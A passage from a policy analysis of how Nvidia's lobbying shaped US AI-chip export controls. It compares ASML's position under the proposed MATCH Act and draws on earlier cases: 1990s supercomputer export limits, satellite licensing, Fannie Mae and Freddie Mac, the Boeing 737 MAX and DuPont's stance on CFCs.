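Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, reportedly spoke to top officials so often that call logs would show a call shortly before almost any decision, including the ones Nvidia lost. Dated drafts of the rules would be more useful than call logs. If Commerce softened a draft the day after receiving a memo from Nvidia, and used Nvidia's wording, that would be much better evidence that lobbying changed the rule. The answers in the table are judgments based on public evidence.

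| Decision | Would it have happened without Nvidia's efforts? | Confidence | Most useful missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | Probably | Moderate | White House memos on the Gulf chip deals |
| H20 released, July 2025 | Probably not so soon | Moderate | Notes of the Oval Office meeting and the American offers to China |
| Affiliates rule suspended, November 2025 | Almost certainly | High | None needed |
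| H200 allowed, December 2025 | Probably not in that form | Low to moderate | The options given to Trump and the source of the Huawei comparison |
| Delays over Megaspeed and remote access, 2025–26 | Unclear | Low | Drafts, Teter's messages and sworn testimony from Commerce officials |

License files could help answer a different question, whether officials judged Nvidia's applications by the published conditions, because they contain other departments' objections and Commerce's reasons for overriding them. The files are confidential, but congressional committees can get them. Brian Mast's committee did, and published the totals for China.

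Some of the other records may become available soon. According to Hendrix, Tim Scott told Huang at the Senate hearing that Nvidia must preserve all its documents on the matter, even tangential ones. Stanciuc reports that Lutnick's sworn interview on December 17 will produce a transcript.

On December 2, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to widen an existing review of how BIS oversees advanced chips. She wants to know whether Lutnick told Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to intervene in the Megaspeed investigation on Nvidia's behalf, and what Nvidia trades Trump and his family made over the past two years (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts*, 2026).

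Lofgren and the Democrats who wrote to Cantor are in the minority until January 2027, so for now they can only ask for information. Notes of Trump's own conversations with Huang may take much longer to emerge. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump would be January 2034.

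## Do foundries and chip-equipment makers press governments in the same way?

Export controls also cost other chokepoint firms sales, including ASML and TSMC. If they can win similar concessions, Nvidia's success probably comes from its position in the supply chain, but if they can't, Jensen Huang's access to the president looks more important. ASML is the best comparison because it dominates its market even more than Nvidia does. It also depends much more on China.

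### What ASML has at stake

ASML has never shipped one of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its Chinese customers buy deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns. The Netherlands restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023, but China still supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025.

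The company expects a share of about 20% for 2026, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. Growth elsewhere probably explains much of the fall, since demand from AI gave ASML record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. If China's share of that quarter was also 20%, it came to

0.20 × €11.7 billion = €2.3 billion

which is similar to the $2.4 billion of Nvidia's best quarter there. But China matters much less to Nvidia's revenue, so losing it would hurt ASML far more.

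ASML could lose much of its business in China under the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, one of the bills that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the fiscal 2027 defense package. The Act would press American allies to adopt Washington's limits on chipmaking equipment. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, close to what it sells in China in a year. JPMorgan estimates a smaller loss, 10% of ASML's expected 2028 revenue, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026).

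ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Nvidia makes the same argument about Huawei's chips. The argument has the same weakness in ASML's case, because China has built up its own toolmakers while it could still buy many of ASML's DUV machines. Senator Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican leading the push for the bill, instead sees China's ambitions as a reason to deny its chipmakers the equipment they need to grow.

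### When a government does the lobbying

Nvidia lobbies its own government, but ASML's most visible advocates in Washington are Dutch ministers. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went there in June 2026 to oppose the bill. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) noted that this was the second such visit by Dutch cabinet members in a short time. In November, Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and might leave ASML unable to do any business in China.

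After a motion against the bill passed with broad support, the parliament itself then wrote to Congress, which was an unusual step. Its trade committee complained that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Members also argued that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced his own appeal to Congress two days later, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

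These efforts don't show how hard ASML pressed The Hague. A Dutch minister can see what the company is worth to the country without being lobbied, which is what Lindblom meant by business's privileged position. The government also has its own reason to object, since its foreign ministry maintains that each country should set its own export rules and calls measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners". It might well object in the same way to a bill that threatened a less valuable company.

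A government can raise a company's problem with other governments in a way the company can't. The Dutch cabinet has worked closely with the EU, whose trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should settle export controls by negotiation. But members of Congress don't need Dutch votes, and the White House has offered little help. 葉 reports that, according to a senior European official, when the EU complained, the White House replied only that the bill was Congress's initiative.

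The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, which threatened sales that Trump wanted to allow. Much of the MATCH Act's burden, by contrast, falls on foreign companies.

### Why each government waits for the other

ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, but companies in several countries make many of the other chipmaking tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. When an export control applies only to the American companies, a Chinese chipmaker may be able to buy a similar tool from Japan. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the result as an uneven playing field for American producers. The MATCH Act's sponsors use nearly the same words in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, where they promise to "level the global playing field for U.S. tech".

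To see why this is hard to fix, suppose Chinese chipmakers spend $10 billion a year on a tool that one American and one Japanese company make equally well. Each company sells $5 billion. Suppose also that each government would give up $8 billion of sales to keep the tool out of China, but that a ban by one government achieves nothing because the other country's company takes all the orders. In billions of dollars, the outcomes are worth:

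| | Japan allows sales | Japan bans sales |
|---|---|---|
| United States allows sales | US 5, Japan 5 | US 10, Japan 0 |
| United States bans sales | US 0, Japan 10 | US 8, Japan 8 |

Both governments prefer a joint ban, which gives each a payoff of 8, to unrestricted sales, which give each 5. But if the United States bans the tool, Japan gets 10 by selling it and only 8 by joining the ban. The same is true in reverse, so each government has a reason to wait for the other. Each company can also truthfully tell its own government that a ban would only help a foreign rival.

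That argument doesn't work for EUV machines. Only ASML makes them, so no competitor could take its orders, and a Dutch refusal keeps the machines out of China without any other country's help. In older kinds of lithography, ASML has Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon. This difference may help explain why China has received many DUV machines and no EUV machines, although EUV machines also matter more for making advanced chips.

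Nvidia can't use the argument against its closest competitor either, because AMD is also American and must follow the same rules. It has to point to Huawei instead. Washington therefore needs much less help from allies to control AI chips than to control the tools that make them, and one government makes the decisions that matter most to Nvidia.

### How the MATCH Act would press allies

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would give the head of BIS and the Secretary of State joint responsibility for bringing allies into line, in coordination with the Departments of Energy and Defense. As introduced in April 2026, it sets out these steps:

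1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials list the equipment and the Chinese plants it covers.
2. They immediately start asking allies to adopt matching controls, and report their progress to Congress within 90 days.
3. By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that haven't.
4. For the countries they name, they issue regulations that put the equipment under American control.

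Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would let Washington regulate foreign-made machines because of the parts they contain. It covers any foreign-made tool with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, which could describe almost any modern machine with electronic controls. Officials could then regulate the machine directly or forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China. ASML controls a chokepoint in chipmaking, but it also depends on American suppliers.

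In the tool example, Japan would no longer gain $10 billion by waiting, because Washington would block the sales anyway. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, presents this as closing the "allied gap" in the controls. That description fits if allies want a joint ban and are only waiting for each other. But the example assumed that both governments value a ban equally. If the Dutch value it at $3 billion instead of $8 billion, they would rather keep selling even if everyone could be trusted to stop, and the bill would impose an American preference on them.

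It also gives allies little reward for complying, since their companies would lose the sales either way. An ally that adopted its own controls would administer them itself, and Washington could lift the American ones. But Sjoerdsma has told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", so he might find it easier to be overruled than to give in.

### Which machines and plants would it cover?

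The bill defines a chokepoint more exactly than most discussions do. It covers equipment if China and the other countries of concern don't make a version in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Officials would apply that test as of the day the bill became law, so a tool could stay covered until the law expired even if China learned to make a comparable one in 2028. Once China could do that, a ban would mostly reduce allied companies' sales.

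Some equipment is covered regardless of what officials decide. This includes every DUV immersion machine (the most advanced kind of DUV lithography), whatever its "overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. Without a performance threshold, ASML couldn't design a product to stay just within the limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20.

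The bill would give American toolmakers the alignment they have an interest in, but it would also tighten controls on their own equipment, including certain tools for etching chips and depositing material on them. An unsigned explainer, *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, puts the three big American companies' revenue from China in 2025 at about $19 billion. They therefore have good reason to support binding the Dutch and the Japanese while asking officials to keep the list of controlled equipment short. Officials could shorten it, because the bill covers many types of equipment only by presumption and lets officials remove them.

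Officials would also decide whether an ally's different controls had "the same practical effect" as the American ones. A Dutch government that wanted to protect ASML could try to influence how officials interpret that phrase instead of lobbying Congress.

Servicing may matter as much as new sales. The bill defines it to include repair, calibration, software updates and training, in person or remotely. An H200 works for years without Nvidia's help, but a lithography machine needs regular servicing, so a government can limit the use of machines already in China by restricting it. The House version would have required officials to refuse all servicing at the covered plants. According to Faisal, negotiators have since softened this, so that ASML and others would need American permission instead of facing a ban. That would be a real concession, and Dutch lobbying may have helped to win it, but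 American toolmakers also service machines in China and had the same reason to want it. The change would also shift lobbying from Congress to the officials who grant permission, whom companies can ask repeatedly.

### TSMC and the Korean memory makers

TSMC has less reason than Nvidia to lobby over AI chip exports. It earns money whichever company sells the chips it makes, and while chips are scarce it can fill its factories with orders from other countries. If Nvidia wins looser rules, TSMC benefits without lobbying, much like the small members of a group in Olson's theory of collective action. The same is broadly true of SK hynix and Samsung.

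Foundries' own interests are more directly at risk where they own plants in China, because a ban on shipping tools there could stop them from replacing or upgrading equipment. The MATCH Act exempts any plant that exists when it becomes law and "remains owned and operated" by a company based outside the countries of concern. A new plant wouldn't qualify, and an existing one would lose the exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company, so owners would find it harder to expand in China or to leave.

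The House text also limits the exception. It covers any plant, whatever the owner's nationality, if the owner has a joint venture or joint research agreement with Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker. Under a literal reading, a Korean memory maker could lose its protection by developing one new tool with a Chinese supplier. That would discourage foreign owners from helping China's toolmakers, which may be the intention.

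The exception is very useful to Taiwanese and Korean companies, but that isn't evidence that they lobbied for it. Congress had its own reason to include it, since closing allied companies' plants would hurt countries whose help the United States needs.

### What is particular to Nvidia?

Any chokepoint firm can make much of Nvidia's case for selling to China, as Dassen's warning about Chinese rivals illustrates. Toolmakers can also point to a competitor in an allied country and ask their own government to wait. This tactic can delay a control for years, and it is possible because the supply chain is divided among countries, not because of anyone's friendship with a president.

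Nvidia has an unusual advantage in the White House, because Huang could take his case for the H20 and the H200 directly to Trump. ASML's advocates spent 2026 trying to prevent a new restriction, and the president's staff referred them to Congress. The money at stake can't explain the difference. If the $19 billion figure is right, the American toolmakers sell about twice as much in China each year as Nvidia would if every quarter matched its best there. But Nvidia matters more to an administration that wants American companies to lead in AI, so Huang would get a hearing even if Trump didn't like him.

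In Congress the difference is much smaller. FYI's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act within three weeks of its introduction. Leaders later put it in the same package as the limits on Nvidia's chips. In July, China's embassy in Washington condemned all of these measures together, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, Chow reported.

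Stanciuc notes that the MATCH Act gained support after the reports about Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, so ASML may lose Chinese sales partly because of a scandal over Nvidia's chips.

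## What happened in other industries where control ran through dominant firms?

Other companies dominated markets that Washington wanted to control before Nvidia did. In the 1990s, American firms made most of the world's fast computers and commercial satellites, and they pressed the government to let them sell more of both abroad. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, held off a stronger regulator for years, and Boeing took over much of the certification of its own aircraft. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support limits on them.

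### Fast computers in the 1990s

Export controls on computers are the closest precedent for those on chips. Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, so the United States required a license to export any computer above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China. In 1992 the threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

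*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes how computer makers lobbied for a much higher limit during the 1992 presidential campaign and throughout Bill Clinton's first year in office. In September 1993, Clinton promised looser controls in a letter to Edward McCracken, the head of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, according to the record of a 1997 U.S. Senate hearing. That month the administration announced it would redefine a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS. The decision followed "weeks of highly organized lobbying", according to Tech Insider's *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*. McCracken later endorsed Clinton for re-election and became a candidate for commerce secretary, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

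The administration loosened the controls again in January 1996. Civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia, could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. Exporters had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 1998) that the number of licenses the government approved fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997.

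That September, Silicon Graphics sent four machines worth $650,000 to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without a license, according to the Arms Control Association. McCracken said Russian officials had told his company the computers were for environmental science. But the Commerce Department had identified the buyer as a nuclear weapons design facility in a 1995 handbook for exporters, Johnston notes, and the buyer's website also made this clear. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for tighter controls, told Congress that under the new system an exporter "makes money if it closes its eyes and holds its nose". IBM computers also turned up at a Russian weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid $8.5 million, the largest fine the law allowed.

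Congress responded in November 1997 with a provision in the annual defense bill. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any of these countries. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a license. American officials also had to visit every such computer after delivery. The president could raise the limits only after a waiting period and a report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security.

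Under the law, officials learned of sales they would otherwise have missed, but the limits kept rising. The limit for China reached 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. GAO told Congress in March 2001 that the president had not adequately justified the January 2001 increase, and it was even more critical of the 2002 increase. *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 2002) traced the 2002 increase to a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report had named ten companies that would be selling machines of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them.

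Commerce officials told GAO they had not studied foreign supply because the industry had already made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department couldn't afford such studies. Defense officials said they had based the new limit on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below the limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

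Some of the increase was unavoidable. Processors were doubling in speed about every 18 months, which would make them 16 times as fast in six years. From January 1996 to January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in China rose by a factor of

190,000 / 7,000 ≈ 27

By 2004 a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have required licenses for office PCs. Buyers could also link uncontrolled machines into a cluster. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (GAO, 2000) reported that clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, well above the limit at the time.

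Technical progress explains the last two increases less well. Together they raised the limit nearly sevenfold in 17 months, to at least 15 times the speed of a desktop computer sold two years later. GAO had found in 1998 that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated foreign sales, so the United States still had leverage when it began giving it up. The limit had to rise as technology improved, but the industry's influence probably explains why it rose so far without anyone checking the industry's claims.

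The 1997 law lasted, but officials struggled to carry it out. In January 2002 they still had about 700 visits to make in China, some to computers that were by then too slow to need a license. The House voted 217 to 207 in 2003 against repealing the law. The government adopted a new measure of computer speed in 2006, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report again did not meet the law's requirements.

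### Commercial satellites and the launch scandal

The State Department used to license American commercial satellites as munitions. Satellite makers preferred the Commerce Department, which weighs trade against security, and Clinton finished moving licensing there in November 1996. The move was later reversed because of events that had happened before it was complete.

China launched foreign satellites on rockets closely related to its nuclear missiles. In January 1995 one of these rockets exploded while carrying a Hughes satellite, and in February 1996 another destroyed a Loral satellite and hit a village. Insurers wanted outside engineers to confirm the causes before they covered more launches. Loral led a review committee that interviewed more than 100 Chinese engineers and technicians and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*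 (2003). The committee gave China a report before Loral had consulted the State Department. Hughes had approval for its own report on the 1995 failure, but it came from a single licensing officer at the Commerce Department, which didn't consult State or Defense.

American officials disagreed about how much this had helped China. A team from several agencies concluded that the committee's advice could make Chinese rockets more reliable, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*. China later reported 28 successful launches in a row. But Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any help had improved China's missiles "only incrementally".

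In April 1998 the New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Two months earlier, Clinton had approved the export of another Loral satellite to China, and Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that Schwartz had corruptly influenced Clinton. Congress nevertheless used that year's defense bill to return control of satellite exports to the State Department from March 1999. Loral later settled its case for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled theirs for $32 million.

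The satellite makers lost badly while the computer makers kept winning, for several reasons. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) points out that the satellite industry was small and fragmented, and that the satellite makers' parent companies depended on defense contracts and had good reason not to fight the government. Opponents of closer ties with China cared more about the issue than free traders did. The State Department wanted its authority back, and Clinton, who was facing impeachment, was in no position to resist.

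The new control was much broader than the problem that led to it. The State Department treated satellite components as munitions too, even if the buyer was an ally or could get the same part elsewhere. The industry spent more than a decade trying to reverse this. In 2012 the State and Defense Departments reported that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control, according to Law360's *Loosening Satellite Export Controls* (2012). In the defense act for fiscal 2013, Congress allowed the change but kept the ban on exports to China.

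Estimates of what the stricter control cost American companies vary widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) reports that their share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, and gives an estimate of $588 million a year in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for the change, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the official figure. The Space Review reports a fall in market share from 83% to 50%, but doesn't attribute all of it to the export rules.

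Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that most of these claims are exaggerated. (ITAR is the State Department's arms export rules, and European companies advertised satellites without American parts as "ITAR-free".) The American share recovered to 69% in 2013, while the State Department still controlled satellite exports. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s had also hurt American satellite makers. The industry counts revenue in the year of launch, typically at least three years after the order, so the high share in 1996–98 came largely from satellites ordered under the earlier State Department controls.

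But the delay also weakens Hoffner's case. If foreign customers stopped ordering American satellites in 1999, the loss would have begun to appear around 2002, when the market share was low. The official estimate of lost sales isn't reliable either, because it came from a survey of companies that had reason to blame a rule they disliked. The controls probably cost American companies some sales for several years, but the recovery makes permanent damage to the industry unlikely.

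### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. Congress chartered both companies, and investors assumed the government would rescue them if they got into trouble. As a result, they could borrow cheaply and came to dominate the American mortgage market. The government's main way to control their risks was a capital requirement, the minimum amount of shareholders' money a financial company must have to absorb losses.

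A 1992 law set the minimum capital for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at 2.5% of the loans they owned and 0.45% of those they guaranteed. A bank needed about 4% for ordinary home loans. Fannie Mae therefore needed 45 cents of capital for every $100 of mortgages it guaranteed, and losses of half a percent on those mortgages would have used up that capital.

The companies' regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, had weaker powers than bank regulators. The companies paid its costs, but it could spend the money only if Congress approved its budget each year, which gave the companies a way to put pressure on it. The regulator reported in 2006 that, when it investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, senior executives told the company's lobbyists to seek a cut in the regulator's budget that would last until it had a new director.

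Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported spending more than $164 million on lobbying from 1999 to 2008, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created. That is about $16 million a year, more than three times what Nvidia reported for 2025. In 2005 the House passed a bill to create a stronger regulator for the two companies, but the full Senate never voted on it, and a tougher Senate bill stalled. The Associated Press later reported that Freddie Mac had secretly paid a consulting firm $2 million to campaign against the Senate bill.

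Congress finally created a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, on July 30, 2008, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were close to failing. The agency could raise capital requirements, and its budget didn't need annual approval from Congress. It took control of both companies 38 days later. The Treasury put in about $190 billion, and the companies eventually paid it more than that in dividends.

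Lobbying was only one reason for the delay. Politicians in both parties wanted more Americans to own homes, and many thought a stricter regulator would make mortgages more expensive. The commission's majority concluded that the two companies had contributed to the financial crisis but were not a primary cause. Still, the companies had helped keep their own regulator weak, and Congress strengthened it too late to prevent the rescue.

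### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly a new type of passenger aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it as safe. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of this work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers. In 2009 the FAA began letting Boeing choose and manage the Boeing employees who did this work. By 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, an FAA official told the New York Times.

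The 737 MAX had new software, known as MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and false readings from that sensor led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator test, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing had also lobbied for a law that gave manufacturers a larger role in certification, and President Trump signed it 24 days before the first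 crash.

Congress reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf and assigns its own staff to advise them. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties, and manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that could take control of an aircraft from its pilots.

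The reform kept delegation because the alternative was so expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress also soon relaxed one of the act's requirements for Boeing. The act required any aircraft newly certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew. Two versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, and after Boeing lobbied for more time, Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements in return.

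### Why DuPont came to support a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, thought that the chemical industry's usual resistance to environmental laws did more harm than good and that companies should work with government. DuPont funded research on the ozone problem through its trade association, but for most of the next 12 years it opposed broad limits on CFCs.

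DuPont largely stopped looking for substitutes for CFCs around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. The substitutes it knew about would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them voluntarily. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut consumption of the main CFCs by half, and in March 1988 DuPont announced it would stop making them.

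A limit could increase DuPont's profits because CFCs were an old product with many producers and thin margins, whereas only a few companies could develop the substitutes. DuPont would gain if

share of sales kept × profit per pound of substitute > profit per pound of CFC

If DuPont earned 5 cents a pound on CFCs and could earn 40 cents on a substitute, it would come out ahead by keeping just over an eighth of its sales volume, before the cost of research and new factories. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes DuPont's strategy as encouraging rules that "raised rivals' costs". American companies had already lost most of their spray-can business to a 1978 ban, and an international limit would also apply to DuPont's European competitors.

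In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The company announced its phase-out later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over much of the world, so profit alone doesn't explain the decision. DuPont probably acted both because the evidence made tighter rules likely and because the prospect of selling substitutes made such rules tolerable.

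*Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (Oye and Maxwell, 1994) uses environmental cases such as DuPont's to argue that regulation works best when the regulated companies benefit from it. It calls these situations "Stiglerian", after Stigler's theory of regulation. The companies defend the rule and its costs are spread widely, so it tends to last. In "Olsonian" situations, the public shares the benefits while the regulated companies bear the costs, so they have a lasting reason to resist. DuPont's position changed from Olsonian to Stiglerian once it could expect to sell substitutes.

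A company can support a rule without controlling it. Falkner (2005) asks whether business influence in the ozone negotiations had become "pervasive, even hegemonic". DuPont's record suggests it had not, because governments went further than DuPont had wanted in 1986. They agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely and in 1992 to do it faster.

Customers paid more under the ban. The limits also threatened to give CFC producers a windfall by making the remaining supply scarce, so Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to limit some of those too.

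### How closely do they resemble AI chips?

| Case | Government's means of control | Industry's influence | What broke or held | Repair | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast computers | Export licenses above a speed limit | Campaign support, trade groups, technical claims | Limits rose repeatedly, and computers reached Russian weapons laboratories | 1997 law requiring notice, visits and written reasons | Delays for exporters and a backlog of visits |
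| Satellites | Export licenses | Preference for a friendlier agency | Commerce's control lasted just over two years | 1998 law, which Congress partly reversed for fiscal 2013 | Some lost sales, with the amount in dispute |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Capital requirements | Heavy lobbying and pressure on the regulator's budget | The regulator stayed weak until the companies were failing | New regulator with its own funding, 2008 | The repair came too late to avoid a rescue of about $190 billion |
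| Boeing | Safety certification | Knowledge of the aircraft and control of the employees who checked it | Two crashes killed 346 people | 2020 law giving the FAA more control over those employees | More FAA staff time and slower certification |
| DuPont | Limits on production and consumption | Market share and knowledge of substitutes | The limits held and became stricter | Not needed | Higher prices and new greenhouse gases |

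The computer controls resemble the chip controls most closely in their details. Both depend on a published speed limit that goes out of date, and buyers can get around both by linking many slower machines. Silicon Graphics's sale and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed both raise the question of how much a seller should find out about a profitable customer. But ordinary desktop computers caught up with the 1990s limits within a few years, while no office PC will soon match an H200. BIS therefore has less need to keep raising its limits than the Clinton administration did.

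The Commerce Department told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, but BIS now treats AI chips as one. A request to loosen the chip rules should therefore face more resistance inside the government, at least from officials who still hold this view.

The satellite case is the best parallel for 2026, when a scandal about one company's dealings with China again helped push controls into a defense bill. It also suggests that a rule written during a scandal can last a long time, even if it is too broad. But Nvidia has far more money to fight back with than the satellite makers had, and more freedom to do so because it depends much less on defense contracts. Foreign customers who wanted to avoid American rules could buy European satellites, but customers outside China would struggle to find an AI chip as good as Nvidia's. American chipmakers should therefore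 lose fewer sales in those countries under strict controls than the satellite makers did, at least for the next few years.

Like the old mortgage regulator, BIS is vulnerable because it depends on Congress for its annual budget. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has tried to get that budget cut. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could count on support from lenders, builders and home buyers in every congressional district, while few voters gain anything obvious from chip sales to China. Congress should therefore find Nvidia easier to resist than it found the mortgage companies.

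Boeing's case is a warning about relying on a company to check itself, as BIS relies on Nvidia to check its customers. The chip controls are in one respect worse off, because Nvidia faces less pressure from its customers than Boeing did. Airlines and passengers want safe aircraft, so Boeing lost orders and more than $20 billion when it failed to provide them. A chip buyer who plans to break the rules wants a seller who asks few questions, and honest buyers have little reason to care whether Nvidia checks its other customers.

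DuPont's support for limits would be the most useful result to repeat, but it may also be the hardest. DuPont could sell refrigerator makers a substitute that did the same job with less damage to the ozone layer. Nvidia can't easily offer Chinese developers a similar substitute, because the computing power that makes its chips useful to them is also what worries American officials. In Oye and Maxwell's terms, the chip controls are Olsonian for Nvidia but closer to Stiglerian for other companies, such as the hyperscalers that supported the GAIN AI Act. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy" and argue that they are often possible because companies in the same industry have different interests.

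Failure was also much easier to see in some of these cases than it would be with chips. The public knew when an aircraft crashed or a mortgage company ran out of money, and Congress acted within two years of the second MAX crash. If controlled chips help a Chinese laboratory design a weapon, the public may never find out. In the computer case, which is the closest parallel, Congress acted only after a Russian minister boasted about his new machines. Without a visible failure, a weak chip control could stay weak much longer than Boeing's certification system did.

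### Famous failures are a biased sample

Four of these five cases are well known because something went wrong. Official investigators wrote much of the evidence after a scandal or disaster, when they already knew which warnings had mattered. Congress rarely investigates a regulator that has quietly resisted a dominant company for 30 years.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 industries have a dominant company that lobbies its regulator, and that regulation fails badly in 10 of them. If 8 of the 10 failures become famous but only 5 of the 90 successes do, the share of failures among the famous cases is

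8 / (8 + 5) ≈ 62%

when the true rate is 10%. The five cases therefore can't tell us how often dominant companies weaken the rules that bind them. They are better evidence of how it happens, and even then the same practices may be common in industries where nothing went wrong. For example, the FAA let manufacturers do certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the MAX crashes.

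## Which legal rules would make the controls harder to undo?

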